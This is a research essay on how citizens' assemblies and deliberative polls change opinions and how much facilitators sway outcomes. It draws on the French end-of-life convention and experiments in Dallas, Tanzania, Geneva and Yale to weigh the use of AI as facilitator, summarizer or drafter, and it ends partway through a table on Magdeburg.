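# The legitimacy of AI-facilitated consensus: evidence from citizens' assemblies

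## How a citizens' assembly works and which tasks AI can take over

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, picked by lot, who spend several days or weekends learning about a public issue, discussing it in small groups and agreeing on recommendations to a government or another public body. Facilitators run the discussions by giving people turns to speak, keeping time and order, and moving each group through its tasks. Assemblies are one type of mini-public, political scientists' term for any group that organisers choose by lot, usually with quotas, to learn about and discuss a public question. Lindell (2023), in *Internal dynamics at work*, dates the first citizens' assembly to 2004, when the Canadian province of British Columbia asked randomly selected residents to redesign its electoral system. Mini-publics in general are older, and DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* reproduces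 a count of 733 between 1986 and October 2023 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

Running a citizens' assembly takes a lot of labour, most of it work with language. Somebody has to write briefing papers, facilitate discussions, take notes, combine the notes from many groups and turn them into statements that members can vote on. AI systems can now attempt all of these tasks. Whether the result still counts as the citizens' own, and whether anyone else should accept it, depends a good deal on which tasks the AI does.

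### A French assembly, from commission to law

France's citizens' convention on the end of life met from December 2022 to April 2023. On 13 September 2022, the national ethics committee had concluded that France could ethically permit assisted dying if it also improved palliative care. President Emmanuel Macron announced a national debate the same day and asked for a citizens' convention. The prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, then asked the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an advisory body, whether the existing framework for end-of-life care suited the different situations people face or needed changes. The CESE organised the convention and published its final report. Borne's question did not mention assisted dying, and it was broad enough for the members to write 105 proposals on ordinary end-of-life care alongside their work on assisted dying.

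**Selection.** Recruiters called randomly generated telephone numbers, 85% of them mobile, and filled quotas on six criteria: sex, age, region, type of urban area, level of education and occupational category. They recruited 184 members aged 20 to 87. Organisers use a lottery because an open invitation mostly attracts older people and those already engaged in the issue, as Lindell notes, whereas a lottery in theory gives everyone the same chance. Quotas correct for bad luck in a small sample, but only on the traits the organisers include. British Columbia's organisers balanced their assembly by gender, age and geography but forgot ethnicity, so they had to appoint Indigenous members afterwards. Thierry Beaudet, the CESE's president, told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that the French draw aimed to reflect the country's diversity, not to match it statistically, and that it had run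 into a problem with the poorest citizens, who often have no telephone.

None of the six criteria for selecting members of the French convention concerned opinions. Lindell suggests that on a salient and polarised issue, having members who mirror the public's attitudes may matter as much as meeting such criteria, or more. The convention's votes are a poor forecast of how the whole country would have voted, both because it had no quotas for supporters and opponents of assisted dying and because some people turn down such invitations.

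**Learning.** The national centre for palliative care and the end of life prepared briefing materials at three reading levels, including twelve patients' stories, a side-by-side comparison of the arguments for and against changing the law, and a survey of foreign legislation. The members also heard close to 70 witnesses, among them doctors, nurses, philosophers, leaders of five religious denominations and practitioners from Belgium, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Quebec and Oregon. Fact-checkers attended throughout to answer factual questions quickly. These arrangements give organisers influence, since whoever picks the witnesses affects what the members see as the main considerations. Lindell is surprised by how little research exists on the role of experts.

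**Discussion.** The convention met for 27 days over nine sessions. Members talked in pairs, in groups of 10, 30 and 60, and in the full chamber, and the organisers reshuffled the groups at random each session. Later, members sorted themselves into "opinion groups" to build the case for each position. Facilitators made sure that everyone could speak and that the work advanced, while separate guarantors checked that the convention followed its principles. Members could take complaints about the method to the governance committee, which steered the convention and adjusted the method in response.

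**Drafting and voting.** The members wrote positions with supporting arguments in the fifth session, reworked their proposals and voted on points of debate in the sixth, and refined the text in the last three. A lawyer, a doctor and a social-affairs inspector served as professional reviewers. Few assemblies wait for unanimity, although people often call their outcomes "consensus". Most vote, often with a high threshold. In the French case, a proposal on ordinary end-of-life care entered the report if more than 66% of the members voting backed it, and 65 of the 105 proposals did. For the detailed rules on assisted dying, the members used a lower threshold of 50%.

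Among members, 76% favoured opening access to assisted dying and 23% opposed it. Members also disagreed about its form. 10% wanted only assisted suicide, in which the patient takes the drug, and 3% wanted only euthanasia, in which a health worker gives it. Another 28% wanted assisted suicide with euthanasia as an exception, and 40% wanted patients to choose freely between the two. The report fairly presents a combination of both as the majority position, but this majority combines the last two groups, which disagreed about how far to involve doctors and nurses.

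Two votes on palliative-care spending show how much wording matters. A proposal to raise spending above the current €3 per inhabitant per year, to a minimum still "to be defined", won 88%. A version that set the minimum at €15 won 51% and failed. The counting rule also mattered, because these percentages include abstentions. Without them, the €15 version would have won about 66%, right at the threshold for passing.

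The final report contains both majority and minority arguments, with sections by opinion groups ranging from people who wanted only the existing law, properly applied, to people who wanted access without any medical condition. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that Macron received the members on 3 April 2023, the day after they finished, and promised a bill by the end of the summer. The National Assembly passed the law more than three years later, on 15 July 2026, by 291 votes to 241, after three rejections in the Senate, according to Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026). The Constitutional Council upheld it a month later, but as AP-HP's *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026* (2026) explains to staff of the Paris public hospitals, nobody can apply it until the government issues the necessary decrees.

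The law follows the convention in permitting assisted dying, but not in the form that received the most votes there, a free choice between assisted suicide and euthanasia, which 40% wanted. *France's National Assembly gives final approval to assisted-dying bill* (Corbet and Petrequin, 2026) describes a text based mainly on assisted suicide, with an exception for patients physically unable to take the drug themselves, which is close to the option that 28% chose. The law is not due to the convention alone, because Macron had committed himself to the subject in 2022.

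### Assemblies and deliberative polls

Mini-publics go by many names. Citizens' juries are smaller than assemblies, and DemocracyNext points out that "panel" and "council" often mean much the same thing, depending on size and country. The most important difference here is between a citizens' assembly and a deliberative poll, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin developed.

Organisers of a deliberative poll survey a random sample, give its members briefing materials, put them into facilitated small groups, let them question experts and then survey them again. They never ask the group to agree on anything, so the result is a record of members' opinions before and after deliberation. An assembly has to write a text together. Both formats could therefore use AI to run discussions, but a deliberative poll has almost no use for AI that drafts joint statements. Because of this difference,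 evidence from one format does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Two senses of legitimacy, and two audiences

Perceived legitimacy is how fair people think a decision process is and how willing they are to accept its outcome. Researchers measure it with surveys. Normative legitimacy is whether the process deserves acceptance, regardless of what people think of it, so surveys cannot settle it. For example, everybody may rate an assembly as fair because the organisers slanted the briefing materials too skilfully for anyone to notice. People may also distrust a scrupulously run assembly because they first heard about it from a hostile press.

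Participants and outsiders also judge an assembly on different information. The 184 French members met the witnesses, knew their facilitators and saw which of their own sentences were kept or cut. Everyone else had the press, the streamed debates and a long report. Lindell treats the quality of the members' discussion as crucial to legitimacy. Following the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, she adds that even an assembly that perfectly mirrors the nation needs the public to trust its members and accept the outcome.

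AI may widen this gap between members and the public. Members who have watched a system draft a statement, objected to it and seen it corrected have some grounds for trusting the final version, while someone reading about it in the newspaper learns only that a machine wrote it. Participants' satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure, but even when it is high, it is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks.

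### Fishkin's trilemma and the case for AI

The main argument for using AI in deliberation starts from a problem that Fishkin described. A democratic process should give every voice equal weight, include as many people as possible and let them think the issue through together, but achieving any two of these goals tends to undermine the third. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe how existing formats fall short. A mass vote is equal and inclusive but involves little deliberation. Online forums let anyone join the discussion, but organised or better-placed groups then dominate. Deliberative polls secure equality and deliberation for a few hundred people but are hard to enlarge. Citizens' assemblies have the same strengths and limitation.

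Citizens' assemblies are hard to enlarge partly because of staffing. Each additional small group needs a facilitator and produces another set of notes, which makes the final synthesis harder. If software can do this work cheaply, thousands of groups could meet at once and somebody could still make sense of what they said. This is a serious argument for using AI, and it is strongest for moderation and synthesis, where human labour is the bottleneck.

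AI facilitation does less to save the other scarce resource, participants' time. Members of the French convention alone spent nearly 5,000 person-days on it. An AI facilitator makes each additional group cheaper to run, but its members would still have to attend for all 27 days. Systems that do cut the time, for example by replacing conversation with short written opinions, may give up some of the deliberation that the exercise was meant to protect. In that case the trilemma would remain, with a different one of its goals sacrificed.

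### Where AI fits into the sequence

Most current proposals rely on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train them further to follow instructions, so that the same model can summarize a document, answer a question or draft a statement.

Researchers and practitioners have proposed at least eleven uses for AI in citizens' assemblies. Translation could help at any stage. The other ten belong to particular stages, and people at the French convention did comparable work for most of them.

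| Stage | Who did the work in France | Proposed uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and recruitment | Prime minister, CESE, governance committee | Group the public's submissions by theme to help set the agenda |
| Learning | National end-of-life centre, witnesses, fact-checkers | Simplify and summarize briefing materials; suggest questions for witnesses; answer members' questions on demand |
| Discussion and decision | Facilitators, guarantors, reviewers, the members themselves | Moderate discussions; measure their quality; play devil's advocate; combine the results of many groups; draft consensus statements |
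| Follow-up | CESE and the members | Explain the results to different audiences |

These uses carry very different risks. If a model simplifies a briefing paper badly, an expert can compare the two versions before any member sees them. If it answers a member's question at a table with no expert, a confidently stated mistake may enter the discussion unchecked. An AI devil's advocate poses another risk, because it introduces arguments that no citizen raised. Organisers can reduce some of these risks by keeping people in charge, for instance by having software alert a human facilitator when someone has not spoken. However, every such arrangement also reduces the savings that made AI attractive.

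Three of the jobs need separate treatment, because success means something different in each.

An AI facilitator moderates the discussion. Some follow fixed rules, such as a timer that passes the turn to the next speaker. Others use a language model to decide when to step in and what to say. Both kinds affect who speaks and for how long, and nobody can rerun the meeting to find out what a silent member would have added.

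An AI summarizer condenses what people have already said, so in principle someone can check the summary against the record to see whether it left out a view or made a rare one look common. A diligent person could do this for an assembly of 184 members, but hardly anyone will do it for 100,000 contributions, which is when organisers most want the tool.

Drafting a consensus statement, a text that most or all members of a group can endorse, departs further from the record because the drafter may write a sentence that no participant has said. Tessler and colleagues study this task using a DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine, and set aside running live discussion as a separate task. Drafts are usually judged by whether participants approve of them. Approval is a reasonable goal, but it can reward vagueness. For example, given the two French proposals on palliative-care spending, a system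 built only to maximise agreement would pick the one without a figure.

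## How taking part changes people's opinions

The main reason to prefer an assembly's votes to an ordinary opinion poll is that members may have changed their minds before voting. Organisers who automate part of the process therefore need to know which part changes members' minds. Members may learn facts or hear good reasons from one another. They may also go along with the others at their table, or answer differently only because a researcher has asked the same question twice.

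Most of the evidence comes from deliberative polls, which probably understate the pressure that writing a joint text puts on members of an assembly.

### How far opinions move, and for how long

In September 2019, 526 registered American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of this deliberative poll, called America in One Room. Participants stayed in the same moderated group of about 13, read arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, and put questions to experts. Another 844 voters answered the same surveys without attending.

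The researchers concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. On each, at least 15% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats started at opposite ends of a 0-to-10 scale. By the end of the weekend, the parties' average positions were closer on 22 of the 26, and by the researchers' count the change was statistically significant on 19. In some of the larger shifts, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for a government-funded bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21%. Each party's rating of the other on a "feeling thermometer" also rose by 13 or 14 degrees, from about 20. The control group hardly changed.

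On some issues, both parties moved in the same direction rather than towards each other. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition to the idea rose from 58% to 75%. The gap shrank because Republicans moved further. Both parties also turned against a $15 minimum wage, Democrats more sharply. Participants ended the weekend further left on immigration and further right on the economy, so deliberation does not simply make people more liberal.

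Opinions moved less in Europolis, a three-day deliberative poll held outside Brussels before the European Parliament elections of 2009. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, compared 348 participants from across the EU with a control group of 729 people who stayed at home. Between April and August, participants' average score on a 0–10 index of favourable attitudes to immigration rose from 5.47 to 5.79, while the control group's stayed at about 5.1. On a second scale, where high scores meant fighting climate change even at the economy's expense, participants' average rose from 5.87 to 6.32. The control group's also rose, from 5.56 to 5.80, so some of this change would have happened anyway. After adjusting for starting opinions and personal background, Sanders estimates that attending raised scores by just under 0.4 of a point on both scales.

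The difference from Dallas is partly due to timing. The American participants filled in their final survey just before leaving, whereas Sanders's last survey came more than two months after the event. Europolis participants had reached 6.65 on the climate scale by the end of the event and then slipped back.

The Americans' opinions moved much further back towards where they had started. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up ten months later, which combined answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, participants had gone from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend and were back up to 4.01. Across all five subjects, the researchers could no longer distinguish the remaining change from the change in the control group. They argue that this matters little for public consultation,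 which aims to record what people think while the issues are fresh. That is fair if a government decides soon afterwards, but less convincing in a case like France's, where the law on assisted dying passed more than three years after the convention voted.

Participants' voting intentions differed from the control group's even after the changes in their policy opinions had faded. Shortly before the 2020 election, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. Participants were better educated and slightly more liberal from the start, but Fishkin and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for such characteristics. They attribute it to a lasting rise in political engagement, since participants were also following the campaign more closely.

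### Information or discussion

Sanders could not find what caused the opinion changes at Europolis. He tested five explanations: the kind of people who attend, what they learned, the quality of their group's discussion, pressure to conform, and the arguments they heard or read. The effect remained after he reweighted participants to match the control group on gender, education and interest in politics, which counts against the first explanation. To test the others, he checked, for example, whether people who learned more also changed their opinions more. He ran more than sixty such tests and found four significant results, one of them in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Chance alone would produce about three.

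His measures were crude, however. He had to judge the quality of discussion from participants' own ratings because the project could afford to code the recordings of only seven of the 25 groups. He could easily have missed a real cause. Experiments that give different people different parts of the process are a better way to find it.

After Tanzania discovered large reserves of natural gas, researchers surveyed 2,000 adults about what to do with the revenue. In an experiment reported in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) compared people who only watched a documentary about gas with people who then also attended a two-day deliberative poll. The Center for Global Development, the think tank behind the study, says that 400 people attended the poll. According to the trial's registration, *Deliberative Democracy and Resource Rents in Tanzania*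 (Birdsall, 2015), the organisers chose them at random from those due to receive the information about gas.

Both groups learned about the same amount about gas, but only those who deliberated changed their opinions. In *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?*, Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (2017) report that these participants became more supportive of selling gas abroad and less supportive of energy subsidies. Their support for handing out the revenue as cash fell sharply, but two days of discussion did not change their opinion on whether to save or spend it. Birdsall and colleagues also surveyed neighbours who had stayed at home and found that the event had not affected them.

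The Tanzanian comparison is good evidence that learning facts from a film is not enough to change people's opinions. It is weaker evidence that conversation between citizens changes them, because the two-day event also included sessions with experts. Perhaps people changed their minds when an economist answered their questions, and the small groups mattered mainly because they helped people work out what to ask. The comparison cannot show whether the conversation or the experts' answers changed opinions, which an organiser would need to know before replacing the small groups with a chatbot that answers questions.

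### Persuasion or pressure

Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, instead studied discussion alone, without briefing papers or experts. In March 2012 they brought 122 students in Geneva together to discuss whether foreigners who had lived there for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. The students talked for 75 minutes in twelve groups of nine to eleven, with moderators who only managed requests to speak.

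The moderator gave the groups different instructions about taking a position. In four groups, everyone had to state and justify a position at the start. In another four, the moderator asked participants to introduce themselves without taking a position. The moderator asked the last four to discuss relevant values and facts first and take a position after about 40 minutes. The table shows changes in support for foreigners' political rights, in points on a 0–10 scale.

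| Moderator's instruction | Average change | Average size of change in either direction | Learned facts? | Extra change for each point by which the rest of the group started more favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a position at the start | 0.0 | 1.0 | Yes | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Take no position at the start | −1.4 | 1.8 | No detectable gain | 1.1 |
| Reflect first | 0.1 | 1.2 | Yes | 0.5 (not significant) |

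Opinions changed most in the groups that began without positions, which were also the groups that showed no measurable learning. About 16% of their contributions to the discussion had no real content, compared with 7% in the groups that began with positions. Their members' opinions also depended heavily on what the rest of the group had thought beforehand. Yet these groups came closest to consensus. When they could submit recommendations together or separately, they handed in ten forms, compared with twelve and seventeen in the other conditions.

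In the Geneva experiment, the worst discussions changed the most minds and produced the most agreement, so organisers who judge success by either measure would have rated them highest. The experiment had only four student groups per condition and no control group that skipped the discussion. Even the one-point changes in the other conditions may partly reflect people answering inconsistently from one survey to the next. Baccaro and colleagues also find it troubling that opinion moved against foreigners' rights, since most political philosophers favour them. This complaint is unconvincing because a good discussion can reach a different conclusion from the philosophers.

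A much larger study also found that people's opinions depended on who sat at their table, but drew a more encouraging conclusion. In June 2010 AmericaSpeaks held meetings on the federal budget in nineteen American cities. Organisers shuffled cards with table numbers and handed them out at the door, so some tables happened to be more conservative than others. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, surveyed 2,793 people at 339 tables on six ways to cut the deficit. Because the seating was random, they could attribute differences between people at liberal and conservative tables to the people they sat with.

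People moved towards the politics of the others at their table. Opinions on particular policies also shifted together within tables, by more than a general move left or right would explain, and equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Esterling and his co-authors call this persuasion, whereas the Geneva researchers suspected conformity when they saw opinions follow the group. The two can't be distinguished from the statistical pattern alone, because having more conservatives at a table adds both conservative pressure and conservative arguments.

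Esterling and colleagues reject conformity as an explanation for the changes in opinion because people filled in the final survey privately. Privacy removes the incentive to write what others at the table want to hear, but someone who has deferred to them all day may by then agree with them. The study's better evidence is that, among people who found the discussion informative, liberals tended to move towards spending cuts and conservatives towards taxing the rich. But the causation may run the other way, since people who have changed their minds have a reason to remember the discussion as informative. Each table also had its own moderator, who could partly explain why people at the same table shifted together on particular policies.

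Persuasion is a less plausible explanation in Geneva. In the groups without initial positions, explicit arguments for extending foreigners' rights made up 2% of contributions and arguments against made up 1%, so members heard very little that could have persuaded them. The most likely explanation for the two studies' results is that both mechanisms exist and that the way organisers set up a discussion affects the balance between them.

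Requiring a group to write a joint statement may not have worse effects than having its members vote. Baccaro and his co-authors cite a Finnish experiment by Setälä, Grönlund and Herne on nuclear power, in which some groups wrote a common statement and others voted by secret ballot. Opinions changed to a similar extent in both, but people in the groups that wrote a statement learned more. Those people did the writing themselves, and an AI drafter would take that work away from them.

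### Why less disagreement proves little

Organisers often present a fall in disagreement as a success. Researchers usually measure disagreement by variance, the average squared distance of people's answers from the mean. But variance doesn't depend on who gave which answer, so two very different discussions can produce the same figure.

Suppose four people rate a proposal from 0 to 10, and consider two ways the discussion might go.

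| | Before | After, first case | After, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Chloe | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| David | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Variance | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Kendall's tau | – | 1 | 0.33 |

At the start, the mean is 5 and the squared distances from it (9, 1, 1 and 9) average 5. Afterwards, the mean is 5.5 in both cases and the squared distances average 1.25. By this measure, the two discussions were equally successful because each removed three quarters of the disagreement.

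In the first case, though, everyone has kept their place in the order. Anna is still the most sceptical and David the keenest, as they would be if each had merely given some ground to the group. In the second, Anna has overtaken Ben and Chloe has overtaken David. Kendall's tau captures this. It takes every possible pair of people and checks whether the one who was more favourable before is still more favourable afterwards. Pairs that keep their order are agreeing pairs, and pairs that swap are disagreeing pairs. The formula is:

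tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Four people make six pairs. In the first case all six agree, so tau is 6/6, or 1. In the second, four agree and two disagree, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. If everyone had moved up by one point, tau would still be 1, because a shift shared by the whole group doesn't affect it.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, applied both measures to two large online deliberative polls run with Meta. The 2022 poll covered bullying and harassment in virtual reality, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries and 6,101 controls. The 2023 poll covered generative AI, with 1,529 participants in four countries and 1,094 controls. The controls answered the surveys but did not deliberate.

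The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform's AI facilitator ran the small groups in both polls. According to the paper, it follows fixed rules rather than using a language model. It keeps a visible queue of speakers, gives each up to 45 seconds and lets the group vote to move to the next item. The control groups held no discussions, so the polls measure the effect of the whole event and cannot show whether human facilitators would have done better.

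In 2022, the variance of answers fell on 69 of 71 questions in the control groups, which answered the survey twice without deliberating. Among people who deliberated, it fell on only 43 questions and rose on 28. Anyone who had surveyed only the participants would have attributed their increased agreement to discussion, although repeating the survey produced agreement more reliably. In 2023, however, the median fall in variance was larger with deliberation (9.3%) than without it (5.8%). Without a control group, a fall in disagreement can't be attributed to deliberation.

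Tau differed more consistently between the groups. It was lower among those who deliberated than among controls on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023, so deliberation changed people's order relative to one another as well as shifting their positions. Median tau was 0.248 with deliberation and 0.296 without it in 2022, and 0.327 and 0.385 in 2023. In 2022, about 38% of pairs of people changed order with deliberation, compared with about 35% without it. Most of the reordering therefore came from people whose answers were unstable anyway, and deliberation added a little.

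Goyal and colleagues take the extra reshuffling as a sign that people reconsidered. It may be, but a low tau doesn't prove that people deliberated well. If everyone answered the second survey at random, tau would be close to zero. Tired participants clicking through a long questionnaire would also lower it.

To study why opinions changed, the same researchers used a language model to code 6,232 statements from a third event on the platform, with 617 participants from American colleges and universities. The model rated each statement as opposing, neutral or supportive. Where a group's statements averaged one step more supportive, its members moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a 0–10 scale. Even members who had said nothing on the topic moved 1.2 points further. The link was stronger in groups whose statements scored higher on "justification", while new ideas made no detectable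 difference.

The justification score measures only whether a statement includes examples or anecdotes, so this result is limited evidence that reasons changed members' opinions. A moving story would score higher than a tight logical argument without an example. The event also had no control group, and members whom the briefing had already convinced would both speak more supportively and change their answers.

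### Confirmation bias and domination

In Dallas, Fishkin and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats who had started at opposite ends of the scale moved closer together, on average, on all 26 divisive proposals. Someone already at 10 can only move down, so some of this movement was inevitable, but on every proposal it was significantly larger than among similar people in the control group. The result counts against critics' long-standing warning that people who deliberate will hear only what suits them, because confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports one's existing view, should be worst among the most committed.

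The online polls offer weaker support. People with extreme views moved towards the middle slightly more if they had deliberated, but controls showed much of the same movement. In the American budget meetings, liberals at tables with a wider range of views tended to become more liberal, which hints at the bias, but the difference was not statistically significant and conservatives showed no such change.

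The legal scholar Cass Sunstein predicted that discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned, which he called the "law of group polarization". Esterling and his colleagues found no sign of this. Conservatives at conservative tables did not become especially more conservative, and the same held for liberals. The same was true at a 2007 meeting on health care in California. Mixed groups, balanced briefings and trained moderators may have prevented polarization at these meetings, but none of the studies here removed those safeguards to find out. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. A review of eighty papers by Caluwaerts and colleagues, cited by Goyal and his colleagues, found about as many reports of rising polarization as of falling polarization.

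Another old worry is that men, the rich or the well educated will sway everyone else. In Tanzania, Sandefur and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups of about fifteen and tested whether opinions moved towards those of the men or of particular social classes. They found no such movement, nor any towards the views of the initial majority or the facilitator. This is encouraging in a country where officials had privately doubted that subsistence farmers could discuss gas policy at all. But the 400 participants made up fewer than thirty groups, so the study could have missed a modest effect. In the American budget meetings, which had 339 tables, researchers did find that people's opinions moved towards those of others at their table.

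Getting to speak is also different from having one's views prevail. In the college event that Goyal and his co-authors analysed, on average 28% of a group's members said nothing on a given topic, even with software managing the queue. How a group decides can matter too. Baccaro and his co-authors cite an experiment by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker in which the gap between men's and women's voice and influence depended on the voting rule. The gap disappeared in groups with few women when decisions had to be unanimous, and in groups with many women when they were made by majority. Deliberative polls don't require a group decision, so their reassuring results on domination may not hold in an assembly that does.

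## How much human facilitators influence the result

Most of the discussions described so far had a human facilitator, who may have caused some of the opinion change that researchers credit to deliberation. The size of this effect also matters for judging AI facilitators, because one that biases a discussion slightly may still be an improvement if the people it replaces bias it more.

A facilitator can influence a group without giving an opinion. By choosing who speaks next, facilitators affect whether the group hears an objection before or after it has begun to favour an idea. They can leave the objection out of a spoken summary, so that members have to interrupt to put it back. They can also reframe a complaint about one bus route as a point about public spending. They add information when a group is stuck, and they close topics, sometimes before everybody has finished. In the Geneva experiment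 on foreigners' voting rights, opinions changed most in the groups whose moderator had merely asked them not to take a position at the start.

Some moderators show little restraint. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, describe meetings that one of them attended in Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city where residents help set the budget. Moderators there interrupted and shouted, and warned that anyone who criticised the city government would get no money for their projects.

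### An experiment with partisan moderators

Spada and Vreeland tested a much milder form of influence in 2007, in an introductory politics course at Yale. The 107 students chose the course's requirements by binding majority vote. They voted first on writing (three short papers, or one short and one long) and then on exams (a midterm and a final on the later lectures, or one final on everything). Before each secret ballot, they talked for 15 minutes in 24 random groups of four to six, each with a graduate student as moderator. The students did not know they were in an experiment.

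Moderators were randomly assigned to stay neutral or to back one of the options. Partisan moderators read out three short statements for their side, at the beginning, middle and end, and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke. Neutral moderators gave no opinion and used no body language. The table shows how many students then voted for the more popular option.

| Vote | Neutral moderator | Moderator backed the popular option | Moderator backed the unpopular option |
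|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 83% (34 of 41) | 97% (33 of 34) | 62.5% (20 of 32) |
| Exams | 94% (46 of 49) | 97% (30 of 31) | 74% (20 of 27) |

In the vote on writing, a moderator's backing raised the popular option's share by 14 percentage points, and a moderator's opposition lowered it by 20.5. In the vote on exams, opposition lowered the popular option's share by 19.8 points, but only 12.4 of those points went to the unpopular option. The share of students who declared themselves indifferent rose by the other 7.4. Backing the popular exam option made no measurable difference, since almost everybody voted for it. The majorities were so large that the moderators changed neither result, but shifts of this size would decide a close vote.

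The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 95% confidence interval for the 20.5-point shift runs from almost zero to 41 points. The interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis treats students as independent, although those in the same group heard the same script and discussion.

*Participatory Decision Making* (Spada and Vreeland, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, followed individual students across both votes. With a neutral moderator, 17% changed their initial preference. When the moderator pushed for a change, 38% did, and when the moderator supported what a student already wanted, none of the 58 students did. The gap between 17% and zero is partly due to students who started out undecided, who made eight of the fifteen changes under neutral moderators and were absent from the group of 58. Comparing only the students who initially wanted three short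 papers avoids this problem. One of 31 abandoned that option after a neutral discussion, compared with five of 25 after a moderator argued for the long paper.

It is unclear whether the endorsement or the argument moved those five, because every statement contained both. One script included the argument that students could use the short paper as a draft for the long one, which is a good reason to prefer that option. That argument might have worked just as well coming from a classmate, but the experiment had no groups in which a classmate made it. The distinction may matter less in practice than it seems, since only the moderator always had the first and last word.

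A rule about speaking turns, with no political content, had nearly as large an effect. In randomly chosen groups, everyone had to get a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice, and each turn had a time limit. On the writing vote, this raised support for the unpopular option by about 17 points, whatever the moderator did. It had no significant effect on the exam vote, perhaps because fewer students dissented there, so the finding is tentative. Still, it is a reason to think that a facilitator or software that only manages turns can affect the outcome.

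Spada and Vreeland suspect that moderators have more influence in ordinary public meetings than they did at Yale, where the students understood the choice and cared about it, and the moderators had no power over grades and complained that the script paralysed them. But moderators could also have less influence in a citizens' assembly than at Yale, because undergraduates may be unusually ready to defer to graduate students, and assembly members have several weekends, rather than 15 minutes, to hear other views and notice if a moderator is pushing one.

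### São Tomé and Tanzania

The most worrying evidence from outside a classroom comes from São Tomé and Príncipe, a small African island state where the United Nations Development Programme organised national forums on economic priorities. The organisers drew moderators at random from a pool of civil society leaders and public officials, and gave some of them more than one group. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, could therefore test whether groups with the same moderator reached more similar outcomes than other groups. Differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes, and opinions tended to move towards the moderator's own.

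The researchers recorded the moderators' preferences a week after the event, so the groups could have influenced the moderators instead. Spada and Vreeland find this unlikely, since the moderators would have to be both highly influential and easily swayed. The objection affects only the evidence on direction, since the figure of a third does not depend on the moderators' reported preferences.

This also doesn't mean that moderators set a third of the country's priorities, because the biases of many moderators with different views can cancel out. If half of them push for roads and half for schools, the groups will differ widely while the national average hardly moves. A single AI system running every table would bring the same bias to all of them, so even a small bias would shift the overall result.

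The best counter-evidence comes from the Tanzanian deliberative poll on natural gas, which Sandefur and colleagues designed with São Tomé in mind. They trained and supervised the facilitators, who encouraged people to speak but did not share their own opinions. Participants gave their final views in private. The researchers also surveyed the facilitators beforehand and randomly assigned them to the 25 groups.

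Sandefur and colleagues found that facilitators' own views had almost no effect on participants' views. When a facilitator was one point more favourable to a policy, participants ended up 0.02 points more favourable, where a point is one standard deviation of public opinion before the event. The margin of error rules out an effect above about 0.07 points. The researchers also tested whether members tailored what they said aloud to please the facilitator, and whether facilitators misreported the discussion in their own favour, and concluded that neither happened. One of these two comparisons does show a statistically significant link, which they don't discuss, but in it accounts of the discussion leaned against the facilitator's own view.

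Restraint by facilitators seems to limit their influence, although the Tanzanian organisers took several precautions at once and nobody can tell which of them mattered. A citizens' assembly can copy the training and the secret ballots, but it has to write a joint text, which gives facilitators opportunities to influence the result that they don't have in a deliberative poll.

### Three styles in Magdeburg

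Facilitators who keep their opinions to themselves can still run meetings in very different ways. In June 2019, von Schneidemesser, Oppold and Stasiak asked each of three small mini-publics in the German city of Magdeburg how to make the city centre more attractive for pedestrians (*Diversity in Facilitation*, 2023). Each group had up to three hours to write recommendations for the city.

Five people worked without a facilitator, using only a briefing, a map and templates for their ideas. Seven had a professional facilitator who mixed several methods. She alternated between solo work, small groups and the full group, had participants telephone acquaintances who might think differently, and handed out profiles of people missing from the room, such as a delivery driver. The other five used "dynamic facilitation", in which participants sit facing the facilitator and speak to her one at a time,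 for as long as they like, while she writes their points on four flip charts. The table shows their average answers afterwards, out of 5.

| | No facilitator | Mixed methods | Dynamic facilitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Easy to contribute ideas | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Learned new things | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Heard differing perspectives | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
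| Will work with others to shape the city | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

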